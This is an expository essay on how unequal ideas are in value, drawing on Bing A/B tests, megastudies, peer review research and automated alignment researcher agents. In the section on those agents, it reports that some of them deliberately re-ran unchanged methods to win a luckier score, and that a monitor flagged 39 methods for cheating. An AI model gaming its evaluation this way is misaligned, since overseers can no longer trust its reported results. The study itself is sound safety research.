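Large sets of trials that share one measure are the cleanest evidence on how unequal ideas are in value. Every idea gets the same test and the same kind of score, so reputation and attention, which distort citations and profits, matter much less. Each result has a standard error, which lets researchers estimate how much of the spread in results is luck. But the trials leave out ideas that nobody built, and they measure only what their designers chose to count.

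### The Bing experiments

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, worked out how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas, and applied the answer to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An early draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), gives results for 1,466 experiments with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for, which Microsoft infers from their behaviour.

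A technical fault in a test can look like a very large effect, and a few such faults could make ordinary data look heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues therefore discarded experiments with any sign of a problem, such as a suspicious difference in size between the two groups. They also included only changes in areas such as search ranking and the user interface, where engineers had similar expectations of every idea.

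Most of the ideas had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036%, about what chance alone would produce. The largest loss was 0.22%. The largest gain was 1.5%, and it alone accounts for about 40% of the variance across all 1,466 experiments. People at the company valued even a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

To separate real effects from luck, Azevedo and colleagues treated each measured effect as a true effect plus a normally distributed error of known size. They assumed the true effects follow a Student's t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with power-law tails, and estimated a tail index of 1.15. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimate of 1.31 and cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too.

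*The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing blog post, quotes a later version of the paper as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. In the lognormal distribution that fits citations within a field, the top 2% of papers get about 18% of the citations.

The result depends on the measure. Three other short-term measures had tail indices between 0.8 and 1.3, but two measures of long-term use had indices of about 4. Bing's engineers consider long-term use more important, but it is so hard to change that they usually base their decisions on short-term results. The measured long-term effects varied about as much as they would by chance, so those two estimates are weak evidence of a thin tail. Still, the big short-term successes may have made much less difference to what the company ultimately wanted.

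Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to newer products or to other fields, such as programmes against poverty. Bing was a mature product by then, and the easy improvements had probably already been made.

### Why heavy tails favour many small trials

Even a search engine with millions of users has too few for all the tests it could run, so testing more ideas means testing each on fewer users. Bing ran more than 250 experiments on a typical day, with almost every user in about 15 of them.

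In the model, the average idea is slightly harmful, so the company keeps the old version unless a trial gives it good reason to change. Small trials produce many apparent gains by luck, so the company should act only on results several standard errors above zero. If it requires five standard errors, it will catch almost every idea whose true gain is more than seven. Azevedo and colleagues use this rule to explain the choice between large and small trials, and the reasoning goes as follows:

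1. Using four times as many users halves a trial's standard error, so the smallest gain that the company can reliably detect also halves.
2. If gains follow a power law with tail index α, halving that cut-off multiplies the number of detectable ideas by 2^α.
3. The average gain of the detectable ideas halves, since it is proportional to the cut-off.
4. The value found per trial therefore rises by a factor of 2^(α - 1).

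The larger trial uses four times as many users, so it is worthwhile only if 2^(α - 1) is more than 4, that is, if α is above 3. The table shows the effect of instead splitting each trial into four smaller trials of different ideas.

| Tail index | Value per trial with four times the users | Total value from four times as many trials, same total users |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
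| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | No change |
| 4 | 8 times | Half |

With a heavy tail, most of the value is in a few ideas with effects so large that even a crude trial reveals them. A bigger trial mainly detects more ideas with small effects, which add little to the total. With a thin tail, hardly any idea is good enough to stand out in a crude trial, so the company almost never changes its decision and the trial is nearly worthless. The company does better to test a few ideas thoroughly.

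Their full proof does not need the five-standard-error rule. It shows that the value of adding a few more users to a small trial of n users is roughly proportional to n^((α - 3)/2). When α is below 3, extra users add the most value in the smallest trials, so the company should test every idea it has. When α is above 3, extra users add almost nothing in very small trials and more as the trial grows, so very small trials waste users.

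In very large trials, the value of additional users falls as 1/n², regardless of the tail exponent α. At that size, the company is uncertain only about ideas with effects close to zero, and it loses little if it decides wrongly about one of them. Bing's trials were far from that size, even with 19 million users.

Azevedo and colleagues estimate that a Bing trial with 1 million users is worth 75% as much as one with 20 million. The power-law argument above gives a similar figure, 80%, at a tail index of 1.15. At 75%, twenty small trials would be worth about 15 times as much as one large trial, if Bing had enough equally good ideas to test.

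That condition matters because the model treats ideas as free and additional ideas as no worse than the current ones. A more modest change would be to test 20% more ideas with the same number of users. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes an estimated 17% productivity gain from this change, which would make it profitable even if each experiment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

### Whether Bing's filter helped

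Some teams at Bing could have found more ideas to test among the roughly 20% that they rejected before any A/B test. People rated the quality of search results with and without each change, and changes with poor ratings were not tested. In a preliminary analysis, Azevedo and colleagues found that these ratings were poor predictors of A/B test results. They suggest that the rejected ideas were as good as the tested ones. If so, the filter was discarding about a fifth of the value.

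The evidence is incomplete because Bing never A/B tested the ideas it rejected. In drug discovery, a low correlation among accepted candidates is little evidence against a filter that accepts only 1% of all candidates. This problem is much smaller for Bing, whose filter accepted about 80% of ideas. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with results across all ideas, the correlation among accepted ideas would still be about 0.4.

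Bing can also test bad ideas without doing much harm. New features often start with a small group of users, and the system automatically shuts down experiments that seriously damage key measures. The trial also usually reveals that an idea is harmful before the company adopts it.

### How far to trust a winning result

The best results of many small trials tend to overstate the true effects (the winner's curse), so the company has to discount what it measures. How much to discount also depends on how heavy the tail is. If true effects were normally distributed, with about the variance seen at Bing, the company should cut every measured gain in a typical experiment to about 40% of its size. A measured gain of 1.5% would then suggest a true gain of 0.6%.

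If the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, the company should discount small measured gains heavily and large ones hardly at all. Azevedo and colleagues calculate how large a measured gain must be for the expected true gain to cover the cost of adopting the idea. Their thresholds imply an expected true gain of about 0.01% for a measured gain of 0.054%, and about 0.05% for a measured gain of 0.081%. The expected true gain is therefore about five times as large when the measured gain is 50% larger. A result far above the noise is probably real, because large true effects are more common than errors of that size.

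Marginal successes on one website often fail on another. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large replications of website changes that earlier tests had supported. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. The paper attributes most of the exaggeration to earlier tests that had less than a 50% chance of detecting a real effect.

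Small trials are thus good for finding exceptional ideas, but they measure ordinary ones poorly. A team that runs many small trials and adopts every change with p < 0.05 will end up with many apparent improvements that are mostly luck. The blog post describes a typical case in which a team adopts 23 changes from 100 experiments and reports that together they raised the website's conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy or sign up) by 28%. An executive then points out that the rate is slightly lower than a year earlier.

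### Behavioural megastudies

A megastudy applies the same design to ideas from behavioural science. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week digital programmes meant to get people to exercise more. Thirty scientists at 15 American universities designed the programmes, and 61,293 members of a gym chain took part. The outcome for every programme was the number of gym visits.

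About 45% of the programmes produced statistically significant increases in weekly gym visits, of 9% to 27%. The best programme offered small rewards to members who came back after missing a planned workout. Only 8% had a significant effect that lasted beyond the four weeks. Milkman and colleagues also asked outside judges to forecast the results, and the judges failed to identify the most effective programmes.

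The best programme appeared to raise visits by 27%, about three times as much as a typical one, but some of that difference is probably luck. If 9% was about the smallest increase the study could detect, the standard error was about 4.6%. With that error, 54 programmes that all truly raised visits by 9% would produce a top result of about 19%. The higher observed result suggests that the best programme really was better than average, but by a much smaller margin than the best ideas at Bing.

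The megastudy's results may differ from Bing's partly because it tested fewer ideas. A random sample of 54 Bing ideas would contain about one from the top 2%, and a third of such samples would contain none. The megastudy therefore can't rule out a heavy tail among such programmes. The programmes were also similar in cost, length and form, and there is a limit to how much a few messages and small rewards can change a habit.

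If effects on exercise really are this similar, then under the Bing model it is better to test fewer programmes with more participants in each. The poor forecasts also do less harm, because an average programme is worth a substantial fraction of the best one, whereas an average idea at Bing was worth nothing.

### Automated alignment researchers

The closest evidence on AI-generated ideas comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They built automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and measure experiments with little human direction. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, going along with users' false beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

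Five AARs worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read earlier results, wrote a short description of a new training method and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. The AAR then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score where the other AARs could see it.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so one benchmark without improvement was enough to make it zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

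The AARs produced 1,601 methods, roughly 150 for most failures. Each AAR cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five cost at most $960 for 48 hours, or about $6 per method, excluding graphics processors. The share of the gap that the best method closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

#### Comparison with human ideas

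Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours for each idea, so one idea could cost $1,200. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the AARs passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

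The comparison favours the AARs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing results, while the AARs learned from each attempt. The AARs' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, while the human figure is the best of one to seven ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 4 points, the top score would be about 10 points too high.

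However, the gains were at least partly real. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AARs had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

On three of the failures, no human idea that passed the capability tests scored above zero, so at least ten of the 30 human ideas scored zero. Some of those ten may still be useful, because the geometric mean is zero even for a method that greatly improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged.

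#### Lucky re-runs and similar ideas

Some AARs deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of unchanged methods, made in the hope of a higher score. One AAR called the process "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The higher of two equally noisy scores for the same method is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, so re-running raises the expected score without improving the method. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

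The AARs' ideas also varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach in the published literature. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. An AAR can test many versions of one approach without finding a different one that works much better, so 150 similar methods are less likely to include an exceptional one than 150 independent methods.

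Giving the AARs more varied starting points made their methods more varied only briefly. In an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, some teams began with five different human ideas. Their early methods were as varied as if they had used about 3.7 families of method equally often. The difference from other teams disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run, variety across all teams had fallen to the equivalent of 1.3 equally used families.

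Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that allowed training only if a language model rated the proposal as surprising enough. The best score rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These were single runs, and repeated runs of the same set-up can differ by more than 10 points, so the filter's effect is unclear.

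#### How much the methods differed

Bing's experiments are roughly a random sample of ideas, but the AARs' scores are not, because later methods built on earlier ones. The spread of scores therefore partly reflects progress during the run. A better test is whether methods with higher scores also did better on a measure the AARs were not trying to improve.

For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ranked every method that had a positive score and passed the capability tests. They then audited four methods from different points in each ranking. In the audit, an AI model invented situations to provoke bad behaviour and rated the responses from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe).

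| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the middle method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the winner was no better than the middle method. Taken at face value, these results suggest that finding the very best method added little once the AARs had a decent one. But the sample has only eight methods, and the scale limits how far apart their scores can be.

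The choice of benchmarks also affected whether gains carried over to other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues gave three further teams only one jailbreak benchmark each. The typical AAR's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but the three winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks they had not been optimised for. A single measure makes ideas easy to compare, but an idea can look exceptional only because it suits that measure.

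### How a bounded score can hide a heavy tail

No AAR method can close more than 100% of the gap, so if a typical method closes 50%, the best possible one scores only twice as much. The audit has a similar limit for prompt injection, where the largest possible improvement was 7.7 points and the middle method achieved 6.2, so no method could have been more than 1.24 times as good. The limit does not explain the deception results, where the middle method improved the score by only about 2 of a possible 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that such small models may not be able to behave much more safely.

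Real-world value may have no such limit. Suppose an untrained model fails half of all test cases, and three methods reduce the failure rate by different amounts.

| Failure rate after training | Share of the gap closed | Average number of uses per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20 |
| 0.5% | 99% | 200 |
| 0.05% | 99.9% | 2,000 |

The three scores are almost equal, but the last method makes the model 100 times as reliable as the first. If value is proportional to the number of uses per failure, value can have a very heavy tail even when the scores are ordinary. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then 1% of methods score above 99%, and 0.1% score above 99.9%. Each tenfold increase in reliability is therefore ten times rarer, so value follows a power law with a tail index of 1.

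Whether reliability is the right measure depends on how much harm failures cause. If each failure does a small, fixed amount of damage, a method's value is proportional to the number of failures it prevents. The three methods prevent 45, 49.5 and 49.95 failures per 100 uses, so in this case the bounded score reflects their value accurately. If one failure could be disastrous, or if nobody can safely use the model until failures are extremely rare, differences in reliability near 100% matter far more.

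Most benchmarks are too small to measure those differences. The AAR benchmarks had about 200 test cases on average. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 200 about 37% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.05% would pass them all about 90% of the time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a method belongs in the last row of the table rather than the middle one.

Bing's main measure also has a maximum of 100%. A maximum hides a heavy tail only when the best ideas bring the measure close to it, and each idea changed Bing's measure too little for the maximum to have any effect.

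The AAR score also cannot fall below zero, so it doesn't show how harmful the worst methods are. The lowest-ranked deception method in the audit had a positive score but made the model significantly worse than no training at all. The capability tests also missed harm, because they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed these tests, although all ten made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

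## How well peer review picks out valuable research

Peer review has produced the most evidence on how well people can judge research by reading about it. Funders usually have to choose from written proposals, and conferences from finished papers, so both ask other researchers in the field to score the submissions.

Much of that evidence concerns whether reviewers agree, which is quicker to measure than whether they are right. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly, because both accept the papers with the most references.

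But disagreement does limit accuracy. If the scores of randomly chosen committees have a correlation of r with each other, their predictive validity ρ can average at most √r, and it can be far lower even when r is high. The limit exists because only the part of a score that all committees share can predict value consistently, and that part has a correlation of √r with any one committee's scores.

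### How often reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, ran the first experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
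| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 2021 correlation implies that ρ is at most about 0.77. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and in 48% of their responses, the chairs who had handled them said that there was no real disagreement. But sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

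The committees agreed even less about the very best papers. One picked 29 for talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.59, about 7 would be on both. The numbers are small, and the chairs also considered how widely a paper would appeal. Still, Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

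Grant reviewers can agree much less than this. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was -0.05, no better than chance.

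Reviewers on the same NeurIPS committee may also have influenced each other. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores was personal opinion, and considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But each committee averaged the scores of at least three reviewers, which should cancel out much of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to about 0.75. If reviewers did influence each other, some of what looked like objective quality was an opinion that only their committee held.

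The NIH experiment probably understates how much reviewers normally agree, because the applications were unusually similar in quality. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, all had eventually won funding, some after revision. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

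More reviewers would help, but at an agreement of 0.08, each application would need about 44 independent reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. There is no obvious easier solution. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, and most of the factors it linked to agreement had only small effects. Reviewers may disagree partly because they use the scoring scale differently. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that Pier's team found each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but the scores for a given number varied between reviewers.

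### Do scores predict later impact?

The largest test of peer review's accuracy is a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each grant's review score, a percentile where 0 is the best, with the papers, citations and patents that followed.

Li and Agha controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's record. They found that a review score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

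Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained only about 1% of the variance in productivity. If one grant had above-median citations and another had below-median citations, the more cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

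These results imply similar correlations, although they sound contradictory. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant received 116 citations and the mean was 291, which fits a lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.3. A 15% drop in citations is therefore about 0.12 standard deviations of log citations, so the correlation is about 0.12. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09.

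Clancy's *What does peer review know?* suggests that their result was weaker because they analysed raw citation counts instead of logarithms. At σ = 1.3, using raw counts lowers a correlation by almost 40%, so a correlation of 0.09 would become about 0.14 on the log scale, which is enough to explain the difference.

### Why studies of accepted work understate accuracy

Both estimates cover only funded grants, whose scores are all fairly good. This narrow range lowers the correlation, as it does for drug candidates that have already passed earlier tests. A ρ of 0.3 across all applications would fall to about 0.15 among the top 20%.

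The same correction applies to conference papers. About seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the papers submitted to it. The correlation between review scores and log citations was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The table shows estimates of what each result implies for all submissions, assuming scores and log citations are jointly normal.

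| Sample | Correlation in the sample | Implied ρ for all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grants in the top 20%, raw citations | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| NIH grants in the top 20%, converted to logs | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected papers | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted papers | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A ρ of about 0.3 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well peer review predicts citations. Forecasters predicting replication achieved a much higher ρ, 0.55 to 0.7, but they could see the original result.

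Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are good at recognising weak papers and poor at recognising strong ones. Part of the difference they found arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. Given an overall ρ of 0.29, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation among accepted papers to about 0.15, but the observed correlation was 0.05, nearly two standard errors lower. Li and Agha found the opposite pattern in grants, where scores were most predictive at the very top, so it is unclear whether reviewers are worse at judging the best work.

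How well peer review picks out valuable research may also depend on what reviewers look for. NeurIPS reviewers separately marked whether a paper could have a major impact, and that mark correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated with citations even more strongly, at 0.25, perhaps because they were more confident about clearly written papers.

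A few studies avoid the problem by following work that reviewers had turned down. In 2009 a US stimulus law gave the NIH money for proposals it would normally have rejected. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim, who found that 7% of normally funded projects produced a paper in the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% of the stimulus projects. Clancy also cites a study of about 30,000 submissions to four economics journals in which, even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations.

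### The 14 papers that three medical journals rejected

A filter that is somewhat accurate on average can still miss most of the best work. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Of the 808 that were eventually published, there or elsewhere, the three journals had rejected the 14 that became the most cited, 12 of them without peer review.

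Editors' and reviewers' judgments still predicted citations to some extent. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. Among manuscripts rejected after review, those with better reviews tended to receive more citations, but the correlation was weak.

The 14 rejections are less damning than they sound, because the journals rejected nearly everything. *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom 2014) reports that 757 of the rejected manuscripts appeared elsewhere, so the three journals published only about 6% of the 808. Journals that accepted 6% at random would miss all of the top 14 about 40% of the time. Journals with a ρ of 0.3 would miss them all only about 4% of the time, but stopping the count at 14 leaves out the 15th most cited, which these journals accepted. A ρ of 0.3 would catch at most one of the top 15 about 16%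 of the time, so the result is compatible with ordinary peer review.

The citations a paper receives after rejection are also an imperfect test of peer review. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains that authors may improve a rejected paper using the reviewers' comments, and that the journal that finally publishes it affects how often people cite it.

Bloom objects that rejection by an editor is not peer review, but for a laboratory designing a filter, the quick first stage matters as much as the careful second one. Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014) reports that 772 of the manuscripts, or 77%, were rejected without review by at least one journal. At that rate, about 11 of any 14 manuscripts chosen at random would have been rejected this way. The future top 14 apparently did no better than that at the editors'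 first look. University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends* reports that editors at *Science* reject about 80% of submissions at this stage.

The next table shows the chance that an idea in the top 0.1% by eventual value passes a single filter, using the normal model from drug screening.

| Share of ideas accepted | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 99% |
| 25% | 64% | 95% |
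| 10% | 39% | 82% |
| 1% | 8% | 35% |

At ρ = 0.3, a filter that accepts 1% of ideas keeps 8% of the exceptional ones, eight times as many as a random draw would, but rejects the other 92%. If most of the value is in the exceptional ideas, a funder using this filter can get a much better return than by choosing at random and still lose most of the available value.

After one journal rejects a paper, its authors can submit it to another. If five journals each had a 20% chance of accepting an exceptional paper and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 67%. If all five made the same errors, that chance would still be 20%. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue for tolerating some inconsistency, because it can prevent reviewers from always rejecting the same kind of paper.

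### Novel proposals

Reviewers may share a bias against unusual ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers to review. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

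Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. After adjustments for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, the most novel proposal scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a 10-point scale. But without any adjustments, the difference was about 0.25 points and not statistically significant.

Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws and that reviewers misjudge ideas outside the established way of thinking, but they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

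Even if novel proposals are worth less on average, a funder looking for exceptional results might want them. Suppose the value of conventional proposals is lognormal with σ = 1, and novel ones have half the median value but σ = 1.5. Novel proposals are then worth about 7% less on average, but they are five times as likely to be worth more than 20 times the conventional median. A reviewer who correctly scored each proposal by its typical result would reject the group with most of the big successes. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) similarly concludes from Siler's data that raising the average quality of published work may increase the risk of rejecting outstanding work.

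### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, a funder could have them remove the weak ones and then choose among the rest at random. Fang and colleagues propose that the NIH identify the top 20% of applications and fund some of them at random or according to its own priorities. This would save reviewers' time and give novel proposals a better chance, if they pass the first stage.

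Choosing at random would probably reduce citations, however. In Fang and colleagues' own data, a score one percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. If a funder could afford half of the top 20%, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve the average score by about 5 percentile points, which corresponds to 48 more citations per grant, or about a sixth of the average. Some of this gain may not be real, since newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations for unrelated reasons. But a score that explains only 1% of the variance can still be worth using when the funder has already paid for the review.

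The Health Research Council of New Zealand had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants when Fang and colleagues wrote. Its adoption is not evidence that a lottery finds better research, but a lottery makes such evidence easier to collect. Chance, rather than review scores, decides which eligible proposals get money, so the funder can compare funded projects that scored high with funded projects that scored low. If the draw includes some proposals that reviewers would have rejected, the funder can also estimate ρ over a wider range of scores.

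### More submissions for the same reviewers

AI is increasing the number of papers that people have to assess. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, and that moderators are seeing single studies split into several papers.

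On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works on better moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit. It applies to the submitter, not to every author, so the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

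When a conference has a fixed number of places, more submissions mean stricter selection. If submissions to NeurIPS doubled and the correlation between committees stayed at 0.59, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would reject would rise from about half to about 60%. The correlation would probably fall, because the same reviewers would have less time for each paper.

If submissions are capped, authors do some of the selection by choosing which papers to send. Their judgement also differs from reviewers'. In a survey of NeurIPS authors in 2021, the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the true rate was about 26%. Among authors with one accepted and one rejected paper, about a third thought the rejected one was better. Co-authors disagreed about how to rank their joint papers just as often.

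## How well people and models judge AI-generated research ideas

Peer reviewers mostly see work that its authors thought worth submitting. A language model can write thousands of proposals without discarding any, and a second model, called an LLM judge, can score them all. Researchers have checked the scores of people and LLM judges against experimental results, later publications and expert opinion. The accuracy they found depends heavily on which of these three standards they used.

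### Novel ideas and duplicates

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of human and AI research ideas. It is now mainly of historical interest because its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, and an AI agent wrote ideas on the same seven topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who wrote which.

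Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 vs. 4.84 out of 10), but the overall scores were not significantly different (4.85 vs. 4.68). The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs during the study.

The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues used half of each idea's reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 66% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 50% for guessing. The best LLM judge matched the reviewers 53% of the time, even though it had picked the accepted paper from pairs of accepted and rejected conference papers 71% of the time.

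The agent also repeated itself, even though its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeating them. It generated about 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were left after Si and colleagues removed those that a text-similarity program matched closely to an earlier idea. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas.

Duplicates reduce the gain from generating more ideas. If the value of ideas follows a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is worth about seven times as much as the best of 200. The number of duplicates counted depends on the similarity threshold, and two similar methods can still perform differently in an experiment. But newer models still have this problem, since 98% of the automated alignment researchers' methods for sycophancy followed one approach.

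### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones from the earlier study. They assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each project took about 100 hours and ended in a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

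| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, their lead could be due to chance.

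Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work. Once they saw results, they also noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poor measurements that they had overlooked. Some AI ideas were impractical as written. Six called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusion.

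A small part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas started with an overall score of 5.4, while the two sets of AI ideas in the first study averaged 4.8 and 5.3. If the 24 scored higher partly by chance, their scores would have dropped somewhat on any second review.

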